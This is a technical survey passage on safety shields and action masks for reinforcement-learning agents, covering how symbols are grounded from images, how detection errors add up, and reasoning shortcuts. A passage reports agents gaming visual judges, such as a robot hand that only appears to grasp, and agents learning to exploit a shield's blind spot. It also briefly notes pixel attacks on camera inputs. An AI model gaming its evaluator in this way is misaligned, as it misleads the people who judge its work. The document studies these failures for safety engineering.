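The convergence result for fixed shields treats the shield and its environment as a single Markov decision process. This argument does not hold for a shield that learns. If an update allows a previously blocked action with a high Q-value, the Q-learning target jumps even though the environment has not changed. In three of the five environments in the adaptive-shielding experiments, the agent's reward dropped temporarily after shield updates.

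Adding the shield's data to the agent's state does not repair the convergence proof for Q-learning. The proof requires infinitely many visits to each state, but the transition counts only grow, so the same combination of state and counts never occurs twice.

Convergence is still possible if the shield eventually stops changing. This happens as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, because the estimated risk of each action settles on one side of the threshold unless its true risk lies exactly on it. *RECREG* proves convergence for tabular Q-learning with a changing shield. Its update gives every rejected action a value of 0, and the proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so a rejected action cannot have a higher value than an allowed one. As the backup policy converges to the safest possible policy, the set of allowed actions converges too, and the Q-values approach those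 of the best policy that the final shield permits.

The proof also requires infinitely many visits to every state and action, including the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to block. *RECREG* therefore guarantees safety from the start of training only if the transition probabilities are known. With a learned model, the guarantee applies once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of trials grows with (H/ε)², where H is the look-ahead and ε is the permitted error in the risk. For a look-ahead of 100 steps and an error of 0.01, this factor alone is 100 million.

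## Extracting symbols from images

A shield computes with symbols, such as "four tiles are free" or "the door is closed", but a camera supplies only pixels, so the grounding function has to translate pixels into symbols. Researchers who work in simulators often skip this step and read the symbols from the simulator's internal state. Most earlier work on agents that follow several temporal-logic instructions assumed a known mapping from observations to symbols, which Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) call unrealistic in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Han and colleagues add that defining the mapping in advance requires complete knowledge of the environment's states, which may be impossible if the states are images.

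### What a grounding function must deliver

At every step, the shield needs only a truth value for each proposition in its rule, so a grounding function for the staircase rule can ignore the furniture. But a function that is right in most images can still fail if its answer keeps changing. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the 2018 accident involving an Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class for the object.

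The same paper proposes writing requirements for the perception system in logic. For example, every new object must get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. A weaker version requires the class to be right in at least four of five frames. Even under the strict version, a car moving at 10 metres per second can cover 10 metres before the system has to classify a new object, so the shield should treat unclassified objects as hazards in the meantime.

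Sampling video more often can worsen hazard detection. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of hazard detection in household videos, found the best results at 5 frames per second. Lower rates missed brief hazards, and higher rates added noise. At 5 frames per second, a robot that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds bases every second action on symbols it has already used.

Safe exploration also requires the symbols to be correct the first time the agent enters a new state, before anyone has collected images there.

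### Correct proofs about wrong symbols

A shield's proof covers only the relations between symbols. If the staircase robot's grounding function labels every image as an empty floor, the proof remains valid, but the robot can still fall down the stairs. An engineer has to argue separately that the symbols match the world.

For some quantities, a known bound on the error is enough, as with the water tank's sensor. If the car in the braking example measures distances to within 1 metre, the shield treats a measurement of 12 metres as 11. At 10 metres per second, the car may then hold its speed or brake but not accelerate.

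### How errors reach the mask

If a harmful action is wrongly classified as safe, the mask lets it through and the agent may choose it. The opposite error blocks a safe action that the agent may need. Usually this only lowers the reward, but if the blocked action is "turn back", the agent may have no safe choice left.

When the grounding function overlooks an object, the mask may allow an illegal action or block a legal one, depending on whether the rule requires the object to be absent or present. In Sudoku, the precondition for writing a 1 is that the row and column contain no 1, so overlooking a 1 allows an illegal move. The precondition for picking up a cup is that there is a cup, so overlooking the cup blocks a legal action. Most safety rules require something to be absent, because they forbid actions near it. Software that treats undetected objects as absent therefore tends to allow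 unsafe actions.

This is also why missing objects matter more than misplaced ones. A safety margin of 10 centimetres is enough if the detector places a pillar 10 centimetres from its true position, but an overlooked pillar has no position to put a margin around. If the engineer knows the room has exactly four pillars, the system can stop when it finds only three, but few rooms are so predictable. Overlooked objects are also common. When *Planning with Vision-Language Models and a Use Case in Robot-Assisted Teaching* (2025) extracted symbols from pictures of kitchens, the most frequent error was missing items, typically small ones such as fruit or soda cans.

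### How small error rates add up

If a classifier reads each cell of a 5×5 Sudoku correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole board correctly with probability 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A single move depends on only eight other cells, four in the row and four in the column, and the classifier reads all eight correctly about 92% of the time. If the agent fills 15 cells and the classifier rereads the relevant cells before each move, it makes 120 readings, and the chance that all of them are right is about 30%.

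These figures slightly overstate the damage to the mask, because some misreadings are harmless. For example, mistaking a 4 for a 5 doesn't affect whether the agent may write a 1. The independence assumption matters more, because a shadow can cause many cells to be misread at once. In the extreme case, the same 1% error rate would leave 99% of boards flawless and 1% completely wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that propositions are independent given the sensor's detections.

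*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives a more systematic calculation. It starts from the classifier's confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Combining this matrix with the controller produces a Markov chain, from which a program can compute the probability that the system satisfies a temporal-logic rule. The paper's example is a car approaching a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The result applies only where the matrix accurately describes the classifier's errors, and the matrix is an average over a particular set of test images.

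### Verified constraints for an agent that sees images

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) describes FOSSIL, a prototype that grew into the first system to enforce formally verified rules on an agent that learns from images. FOSSIL played the Atari game *Road Runner* and located the car and the coyote by template matching, or searching the image for copies of a stored picture. Fulton and colleagues acknowledged that nothing ensured the matching was robust. They named properties a vision system would need, including object permanence and insensitivity to certain changes in lighting.

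Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the templates with a neural network. Their method, VSRL, has four steps:

1. **Train the detector.** A program pastes one picture of each safety-relevant object onto a background at random positions, with rotations and flips. From these artificial images, the network learns to estimate, for each point on a coarse grid, the probability that an object of a given class is centred there.
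2. **Extract positions.** An object counts as detected where this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring grid point has a higher one. The result is a list of classes and positions.
3. **Prove the constraints.** The engineer describes the possible motions with differential equations and gives conditions under which each action is allowed. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that a controller obeying these conditions never breaks the rule. The conditions then become a monitor that labels every action as safe or unsafe.
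4. **Filter the actions.** PPO sees the image and proposes an action. The monitor checks the proposal against the detected positions. If it is unsafe, the system executes a randomly chosen safe action instead.

This is post-shielding, and the policy never needs the list of positions. Only the objects in the safety rule need a trained detector, so the policy can learn to collect other objects without one.

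The safety theorem assumes that the detector finds every safety-relevant object and places it within ε of its true position. It also assumes that the starting state is safe, that a safe action is always available, and that the models of the agent and the environment cover everything that can happen. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, continues to hold after every step, and implies the safety rule. Under these assumptions, the *detected* state satisfies the rule at every step.

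Extending the guarantee to the true state requires the assumption about ε and a margin in the rule. If the measured positions of the robot and an obstacle are each wrong by at most ε/2, the measured distance between them is wrong by at most ε. A rule that keeps the measured distance above ε therefore prevents a collision.

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with ordinary PPO in four simple simulated worlds. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

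| Task | Reward, PPO / VSRL | Unsafe actions in training, PPO / VSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10.5 / 10.5 | 7,500 / 0 |
| Follow another car | 529 / 967 | 13,983 / 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 / 0.228 | 3,733 / 0 |
| Clean up among obstacles | −0.25 / −0.225 | 3,819 / 0 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, which the agent earns reward for removing, so the reward encourages collisions. The shield still prevented collisions.

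The assumption about the detector is demanding, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild. It has to hold in every image, and testing can support it only statistically. If a detector makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.1%. At ten decisions per second, that could still mean an error every 100 seconds on average. The benchmark was also easy for a detector, because the worlds were visually simple and objects always had the same size.

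### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, seem to remove the need for a separate detector for each object. An engineer can turn each proposition into a question for the model, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a symbolic planner that used a model to check whether each action's preconditions held and whether its effects had occurred.

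Five open models solved an average of 46% of tasks with coloured blocks but only 5% of tasks in a simulated household. In the block world, the stronger models were almost always right about relations such as "on" and "left of". In the household, even the strongest stayed below 90% accuracy on "next to", "open" and "reachable". One episode can require up to 120 answers. If each is independently right 90% of the time, the chance that all are right is about three in a million. The planner could recover from some errors by checking again and replanning, but wrongly rejected preconditions often led to dead ends, and wrongly accepted ones led to repeated illegal actions. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports a similar gap on real robots, where proposition classification was much better than the planning that depended on it.

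In the household tasks, models that chose actions directly did better, with a 34% success rate. This is weak evidence that they saw the scene correctly, because one model solved 24% of these tasks both with its usual images and with blank ones.

A model can label most images correctly and still miss the most dangerous situations. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to label 34,912 frames from robot navigation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73%, but no configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames. With a history of 32 images, the most accurate model, Qwen, recognised 92% of the safe frames, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Adding data from the robot's motion and distance sensors raised the share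 of potentially unsafe frames it recognised to 50%.

Farooq and colleagues conclude that such models can support early safety monitoring. However, the results are too poor for a shield. Also blocking actions in "potentially unsafe" frames would catch more hazards, but Qwen still missed half of those frames. The designer cannot simply rely on confident answers either, because another model, InternVL, was in some settings more confident when it was wrong.

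A score may also respond to something other than danger. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. Some researchers use the difference between its match to "safe" and "dangerous" captions as a training signal. In a simulated racing task, this score fell about 20 steps before a collision, but the drop was large when hazards were far away and too small to confirm when they were near. Negating the "safe" captions hardly changed the result. The score mainly measured whether the image looked like a car on a racetrack, and it fell because the image looks less like that when the car is off course.

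Some designs use the language model only for general knowledge. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model names pairs of objects that should not come together, and a segmentation program and a depth camera locate them. This division seems sensible because the models judge spatial relations poorly, but an object that the model fails to name gets no protection.

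### Detectors trained on hazards

Training on the hazards themselves works much better. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a small network that checks a robot arm's planned movements for about the next second. The robot's policy contains a video model, which generates images of the movements' predicted results. The network takes in these images, the current camera views, the robot's state and the planned commands. If it estimates a high risk, the robot retreats. Shan and colleagues trained it on about 25,000 examples, which they labelled by executing the movements and recording collisions, drops and other hazardous events.

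The network combines grounding, look-ahead and the safety rule in a single learned judgement, so it cannot prove that an action is safe. Its error rates still show what current perception can achieve. The table reports balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of hazards detected and the percentage of safe movements accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | 300 test questions | 1,352 further examples | Unseen tasks |
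|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten untrained multimodal models | 73.0% | not run | not run |
| Vision-language model trained on the same data | 91.1% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| Shan and colleagues' network | 94.2% | 92.1% | 75.9% |

The ten general models included GPT-6-Astra, which scored 72.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 63.3%. They received neither the generated images nor examples. With richer inputs and one example per category, the best of them reached 81%. When a knife moved near a person's hand, the models tended to respond to the knife but not to the position of the hand.

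On the 1,352 further examples, the trained network missed 7.5% of the hazards and rejected 8.1% of the safe movements. In 400 simulated trials on tasks it was trained on, it reduced the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. On a real arm, after some additional training, it reduced staged hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 runs.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) keeps perception and filtering separate. A depth camera locates a hazard at the start, and the shield keeps the arm out of an ellipsoid around it. A tracking program moves the ellipsoid when the hazard moves. In simulation, collisions fell from 66% to 27% of episodes, and a real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs instead of 11. When the program stopped updating the hazard's position, the shield became much less effective.

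### New scenes, cameras and attacks

Unfamiliar tasks cause the largest measured drop in performance. On tasks it had not trained on, Shan and colleagues' network fell from above 92% to 76% balanced accuracy, and its reduction in hazardous trials fell from 60% to 42%.

Changing the camera position can remove the signal completely. Tetteh and Fleming rendered identical simulated situations from four viewpoints. In the racing task, the score reliably fell before collisions only in the driver's view, while in another task it did so only in the overhead view.

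The evidence on lighting is less clear. Shan and colleagues also tested their network in randomised scenes, which vary lighting and clutter, among other things. Hazardous events occurred in 8 of 80 trials in the randomised scenes and 5 of 80 in the standard ones. Without the network, the figures were 22 and 17, so the randomised scenes were already more dangerous. The difference between 8 and 5 is too small to show that the detector performed worse in them.

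An attacker can also alter the images. *CIVA* (2026) studies small pixel changes to camera images that mislead a trained agent. A grounding function that reads the same images is exposed to the same kind of attack. Hunt and colleagues had already named robustness to such attacks as the next step for their detector.

A shield can account for uncertain readings by tracking several possible states, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that the shield cannot recover information the sensor never supplied.

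### How learning changes what the detector sees

Even if the world stays the same, the images the detector receives change as the agent learns. Suppose a detector errs in 40% of images from one dark corner and in 0.6% of all others. If an untrained agent spends 1% of its time in the corner, the overall error rate is about 1%. If the agent then learns that the best route goes through the corner and spends 30% of its time there, the rate rises to about 12%, even though the detector is unchanged and the original test was accurate for the original policy.

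*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) measured this effect in simulated navigation. The detector had been calibrated on a fixed sample of states. Changing one weight in the route planner moved the robot further from those states, and misdetections rose from 54% to 64%. Collisions nevertheless fell from 14% to 2%, presumably because the new routes were less dangerous. The paper's own calibration method, designed to withstand such shifts, kept misdetections at 0% and 2%.

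Recalibrating after each policy update does not fully solve the problem, because using the new data to adjust the shield changes the agent's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. It is worse around pedestrians, because they also react to the robot. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) computes a separate error bound for each region of the state space. In the example, this would reveal the 40% error rate in the corner before the agent started going there, if the test data included enough images of the corner.

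Learning can also lead the agent towards errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment where people judged a simulated robot hand from a single camera view. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Automatic judges have the same weakness. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that robots trained on visual judgements from GPT-5 or Gemini often reached states that the model rated as progress, while true success stayed near zero. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots increasingly manipulated the wrong object even as their success rate rose, and the usual accuracy check on the judge did not reveal the problem.

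In these three cases the faulty judgement was the reward. An agent gains from a shield's error only if the wrongly allowed action earns more reward than the alternatives, so the pressure to exploit it is weaker. But a shortcut past the stairs does earn more, because it saves time whenever the agent doesn't fall. If the detector misses the top stair from one angle, an agent that happens to approach from that angle can take the shortcut, and training makes it approach that way more often. Engineers therefore need to keep testing the detector on images from the current policy, especially where the shield has begun to allow actions that it used to block.

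## Learning symbols and masks during training

The detectors in the previous section learned from labelled pictures or recorded hazards. Neuro-symbolic Action Masking (NSAM), by Han and colleagues, instead trains the grounding function while the agent learns its task. The only label is one bit per action, which records whether the action led to a violation. The engineer writes the rules, and a neural network learns from the violations which symbols fit which images.

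### What the engineer supplies

The largest test of NSAM on images is 5×5 Visual Sudoku, where the agent sees a board of handwritten digits as a 140×140-pixel picture. The method needs four inputs:

- **Propositions.** Each one states that a certain cell contains a certain number. With 25 cells and 5 numbers there are 125.
- **Preconditions.** There is one for each of the 125 actions, which write one number in one cell under the usual Sudoku rule.
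- **A domain constraint.** This formula describes which states are legal. For example, a cell cannot contain both a 1 and a 2. For this board the constraint has 782 clauses.
- **A violation label.** After each action, y is 1 if the states before and after it both satisfy the domain constraint, and 0 otherwise.

A person or an automatic checker can supply the label. Noticing a violation is often easier than describing a scene. For instance, a bump sensor detects that a robot has hit something without identifying the object.

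### A diagram that contains only legal states

The 125 propositions have 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷) possible combinations of truth values, most of which are illegal. NSAM represents the legal ones with a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD). This is a circuit of AND and OR gates in which at most one input of each OR gate can be true at a time. The inputs of each OR gate have probabilities that add up to 1.

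Han and colleagues illustrate the diagram with three propositions and the constraint

(p₁ ↔ p₂) ∨ p₃,

which means that p₁ and p₂ have the same truth value, or p₃ is true, or both. A circuit for this constraint can start with an OR gate that separates two cases. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, p₃ is free. If they differ, p₃ must be true.

Suppose the first case has a probability of 0.6. Within it, p₁ and p₂ are both false with probability 0.9, and p₃ is false with probability 0.6. In the other case, p₁ and p₂ are equally likely to be the true one. Multiplying along each path gives the whole distribution:

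| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.324 |
| false | false | true | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.216 |
| true | true | false | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.036 |
| true | true | true | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.024 |
| true | false | true | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.200 |
| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.200 |
| true | false | false | no path | 0 |
| false | true | false | no path | 0 |

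The two zeros come from the circuit's structure, so they stay zero whatever the other numbers are. Even an untrained network therefore cannot produce a description that breaks the constraint, such as a cell with two digits.

### From the image to the mask

A neural network called the gating function outputs the probabilities in the diagram from the image. The software then finds the most probable combination of truth values and checks every precondition against it to produce the action mask. PPO trains the masked policy.

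Picking the single most probable combination is a yes-or-no step with no useful gradient, so the gating function learns from the whole distribution. The estimated probability that action a is allowed is

P̂(a | s) = Σ Pr(m | s), summing over all combinations m that satisfy the precondition of a,

and the loss for one recorded action is the cross-entropy

L = −[y log P̂(a | s) + (1 − y) log(1 − P̂(a | s))].

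Suppose an action in the example requires p₃ to be false. Two rows of the table satisfy this, so P̂ is 0.324 + 0.036 = 0.36. If the agent takes the action without a violation, the loss is 1.02, and training raises the probability of those two rows. If the action causes a violation, the loss is 0.45, and training lowers that probability.

The complete training loop is:

1. Compile the domain constraint into a diagram. This happens once, before training.
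2. At each step, compute the mask, sample an allowed action, execute it, and store the state, the action and the label.
3. At the end of each episode, update the policy with PPO and leave the gating function unchanged.
4. Every 1,000 steps, update the gating function 1,000 times on batches of 128 stored records.

In the published pseudocode, step 4 can occur in the middle of an episode. The policy update may then use a different mask from the one used to sample actions, so an implementation should save the mask from each step.

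### Results on 16 puzzles

Han and colleagues tested NSAM on four sizes each of Sudoku, Visual Sudoku and N-Queens, where the agent places N queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They also used four graph-colouring tasks, in which neighbouring nodes need different colours. In ordinary Sudoku, the agent gets the board as a vector of numbers instead of an image. The table compares NSAM with PPO and with a soft shield, which makes risky actions less probable without excluding them. It gives violations as the percentage of episodes with at least one violation.

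| Task | Violations, PPO | Violations, soft shield | Violations, NSAM | Reward, PPO / soft shield / NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku 2×2 | 14.9 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 / −0.8 / 1.3 |
| Sudoku 3×3 | 99.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 / −0.9 / 1.6 |
| Sudoku 4×4 | 100 | 15.7 | 0.6 | −2.6 / −2.2 / 2.1 |
| Sudoku 5×5 | 100 | 18.3 | 4.3 | −5.2 / −3.3 / 2.7 |
| 4 queens | 99.8 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 1.0 |
| 6 queens | 100 | 12.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
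| 8 queens | 100 | 41.6 | 1.1 | −0.1 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 10 queens | 100 | 98.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 / −1.6 / 1.0 |
| Graph 1 | 98.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 1.0 |
| Graph 2 | 100 | 18.7 | 0.7 | −2.8 / −2.8 / 1.0 |
| Graph 3 | 100 | 7.5 | 0.4 | −2.6 / 0.1 / 1.0 |
| Graph 4 | 100 | 11.2 | 0.2 | −2.3 / −2.1 / 1.0 |
| Visual Sudoku 2×2 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 6.1 | 1.2 / −0.5 / 1.2 |
| Visual Sudoku 3×3 | 99.6 | 34.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 / −0.4 / 1.5 |
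| Visual Sudoku 4×4 | 100 | 38.2 | 0.6 | −1.3 / −0.5 / 1.9 |
| Visual Sudoku 5×5 | 100 | 53.7 | 2.5 | −2.2 / −1.4 / 0.8 |

NSAM had the fewest violations on every task, and no method earned more reward. The comparison with PPO proves little, because PPO is not given the rules. The soft shield is a fairer comparison, and on 5×5 Visual Sudoku its violation rate was 53.7%, against 2.5% for NSAM. These rates are the share of episodes with at least one violation, so they are higher than the rates per move. If an episode takes 25 moves and errors are independent, they correspond to about 3% and 0.1% of moves.

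On the 5×5 board, NSAM's reward fell from 2.7 to 0.8 when it had to read images, but its violations did not increase. Han and colleagues don't explain the drop. Misread digits are a plausible cause, because they can block legal moves without causing violations.

Han and colleagues tested whether the diagram matters by replacing it with an ordinary three-layer network. They describe the resulting performance as "highly unstable" and show learning curves but no summary figures. An ordinary network can put two digits in one cell, and the preconditions then apply to an impossible board.

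Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows why the rules save so much data. They used a single violating move to train NSAM and, separately, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. PPO lowered the probability of only that move, while NSAM lowered the probabilities of four moves because the preconditions connect them.

### What the puzzle results leave open

NSAM learns from violations, so it has to commit some. Its violation rate was higher early in training, when the gating function was still untrained. (The paper calls the percentages in its table both "final" rates and rates during training, so they may leave out part of this period.)

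No algorithm can avoid such mistakes entirely if it has to learn the mask by trying actions. Reboul and colleagues prove that in the worst case the expected loss of reward over T episodes of H steps is at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1),

where d is the number of independent unknowns in the mask. In their proof, only one action in the first state is valid, and any other ends the episode with nothing. With 125 unknowns and enough episodes, the agent loses at least 31 full episodes' worth of reward. This holds even though every attempt reveals the action's exact validity score, without noise. Rules that connect actions help by reducing the number of independent unknowns. Reboul and colleagues also show that an agent can sometimes learn the mask cheaply by testing actions near the end of an episode, when little reward is left to lose. That is useful if a mistake wastes time, but a robot that falls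 down the stairs in the last step is just as broken.

Training in a simulator would make violations harmless, but a simulator that detects violations automatically usually has access to the true state, so it could label every proposition directly. The weak label is most useful on a physical system that can sense a violation but cannot label the individual propositions. Collecting it there is also most dangerous, because the violations are real.

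The agent also gets feedback only on actions it tries, so a violation can correct a wrongly allowed action, but a wrongly blocked one gets no label. Feedback from other actions that depend on the same symbols may still correct how those symbols are read, but this is not guaranteed.

Another weakness is that the mask is based only on the most probable combination of truth values. In the three-proposition example, p₃ is false in that combination, so the mask allows the action that requires p₃ to be false, even though the diagram gives only a 36% probability that the action is allowed. With 125 propositions, even the most probable combination may have a tiny probability. Comparing P̂ with a threshold would be better for a safety rule, and the diagram already makes this possible.

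The method also depends on a correct domain constraint. If the constraint excludes a state that can occur, the diagram gives the true description a probability of zero, regardless of how much data it is trained on. This happens in every state that already violates the constraint, so NSAM always misreads a board that has two 1s in a row. This hardly matters for a puzzle, but a robot that has entered a forbidden zone needs a correct description to get out. Han and colleagues leave unknown and incorrect constraints to future work.

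The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints. It is compiled only once, and each later query takes time proportional to its size, but it must fit in memory. The largest Sudoku board in the tests was 5×5, and a 9×9 board has 729 propositions. All 16 tasks are puzzles with fixed rules, where a violation does no damage and each precondition depends only on the current state. NSAM learned symbols from weak labels in these tasks, but they do not include moving obstacles or actions that become unsafe only later.

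### Right answers from wrong symbols

Even with correct rules and perfect labels, the network may learn the wrong symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls it a reasoning shortcut when a system reaches correct answers that follow its rules but does so from wrongly grounded symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already used the term.

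In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian still makes the car stop whenever it should, so the training labels never reveal the confusion. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will treat a pedestrian in the road as a red light and drive on during an emergency.

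Formally, let g be the true values of the symbols, α(g) the values that the network reports, and β(g) the answer that follows from g under the rules. A reasoning shortcut is any α, other than the correct one, for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima of the training loss. A network with a shortcut has nothing left to improve, so longer training does not help, and neither do more examples of the same kind.

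A task can have many shortcuts. For example, a task might show two images, each of a 0 or a 1, with a label that records only whether they differ. A network that reads both images together can fit the labels while reporting 00 or 11 for either equal pair and 01 or 10 for either unequal pair. This gives 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same small network reads each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. NSAM's gating function reads the whole board at once, so it need not read a 3 the same way in every corner.

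*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as "pedestrian" and "red light" being interchangeable in the rule about stopping. But symmetry does not predict which shortcuts a trained network will learn. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on digit arithmetic and found 94 shortcuts, all in cases where a product was zero. If one factor is zero, the label gives no information about the other. Twelve other answers also allowed ambiguous readings, but no shortcuts appeared for them. Similarly, in Sudoku, if a row already contains a 1, the label for writing another 1 there gives no information about the column.

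A network can also satisfy a rule such as "if P, then Q" trivially by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out. In NSAM, reading every board as empty would satisfy the whole domain constraint and allow every action. Only the recorded violations contradict this reading, so the method needs them to learn anything useful.

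### Swapping two digits in Sudoku

Sudoku seems highly susceptible to shortcuts. If the network classifies every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, no new duplicates appear in any row or column, so the domain constraint still holds.

Experiments with SATNet, a neural-network layer that learns logical rules, confirm that the constraint alone does not determine the digits. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) reports that SATNet solves just as many puzzles, without retraining, after any permutation of the digits' codes. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023), Chang, Flokas and Lipson removed the labels that connect the digit images to symbols, and SATNet then solved none of the visual test puzzles.

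The fixed names of NSAM's actions give it additional information. Suppose the network swaps 1 and 2, so it reads a 1 in the top row as a 2. The mask then allows "write 1" in that row. When the agent tries it, the row has two 1s and the label is 0. The network had given this action a high probability of being allowed, so the loss is large and training pushes the network away from the swap. A swap would go unnoticed only if the action names were swapped too. The action names remove this ambiguity if the agent tries such moves often enough.

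The argument gives a general test. Labels from all the actions leave a misreading α undetected exactly when it preserves the truth value of every precondition in the training states:

precondition of a is true for α(g) if and only if it is true for g, for every action a.

Some misreadings of Sudoku pass this test. On a 2×2 board, a 1 in either the top-right or the bottom-left cell blocks writing 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A network that always swaps the top-right and bottom-left cells when reading the board therefore computes every precondition correctly. On larger boards, a single 1 blocks the rest of its row and column, so its position can be worked out from the blocked cells.

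A misreading that passes the test is harmless as long as the rules and the kinds of states stay the same, because the mask is still correct, but it becomes dangerous when someone changes a rule. If the 2×2 puzzle gets a new rule about the top-right cell alone, the mask applies it to the wrong cell. The same can happen if the network confuses the pedestrian with the red light, since the precondition of "drive on" requires both to be absent. Being able to edit rules without retraining should be an advantage of symbolic masks, but it is safe only if the old rules determined what the symbols mean.

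Engineers can look for such ambiguities before training. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) calls a symbol ungroundable through a formula if replacing it with another symbol leaves an equivalent formula. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. Because the order of the two items doesn't matter, the agent can learn the task perfectly with their names exchanged. An algorithm from *Neural Reward Machines* finds all the shortcuts that a task's formula permits, more than a thousand times as fast as trying every mapping. It found an extremely large number of shortcuts in formulas that researchers commonly use.

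The most reliable remedy is to label some images with the symbols that matter most, such as "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues also describe a method that trains 5 to 10 networks to disagree about the symbols while still getting the answers right. The symbols they disagree on are ambiguous, so a shield could treat them as unknown and block the actions that depend on them, although the shortcut remains. Han and colleagues report only rewards and violations, not the accuracy of individual propositions, so their results do not show whether NSAM learned any shortcuts.

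### Predicting validity without symbols

Zabounidis and colleagues predict directly which actions are valid, without symbols, and call this feasibility classification. The policy network gets one additional output per action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. These outputs use the same internal features as the policy. During training, a hand-written function computes the true validity of all actions from the game's internal state. Its results serve as both the oracle mask and the labels for the classifier. After training, the classifier can replace the oracle by allowing every action with an estimated probability above 0.5.

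The function labels all 43 Craftax actions in every state, so the agent never has to commit a violation to get a label. NSAM gets only one label per step, for the action the agent took.

Some classification errors matter more than others. If the classifier forbids an action that the agent would almost never choose, its behaviour hardly changes. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore compare the policy under the true mask with the policy under the predicted mask and give each action the weight

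w(a) = π(a | s) · |log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s)|.

These weights resemble the terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The program scales them to add up to 1 in each state and multiplies each action's classification loss by its weight. For this calculation, it gives forbidden actions a logit of −20 instead of −∞ to keep the logarithms finite. If the classifier wrongly forbids two actions in the same state, one that the policy would choose 50% of the time and one that it would choose 1% of the time, the first gets over 50 times the weight of the second.

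When the two masks agree in a state, all the weights are zero, and scaling them divides zero by zero. An implementation needs a small constant to prevent this, and the classifier then learns almost entirely from states where its mask is wrong.

The table shows average returns in Craftax for three networks. "KL" marks agents trained with an oracle mask and the KL-weighted loss. "Focal" marks agents trained with focal loss, which also gives more weight to difficult examples but does not account for how probable each action is under the policy.

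| Network | Unmasked training | KL, true masks | KL, predicted masks | Focal, predicted masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 26.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| Largest | 43.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |

The KL weighting clearly works better than focal loss when the agent relies on predicted masks. For the largest network, it also raised the return with true masks to 48.8, compared with 45.6 without a classifier. Learning to recognise valid actions seems to have improved the features that the policy uses.

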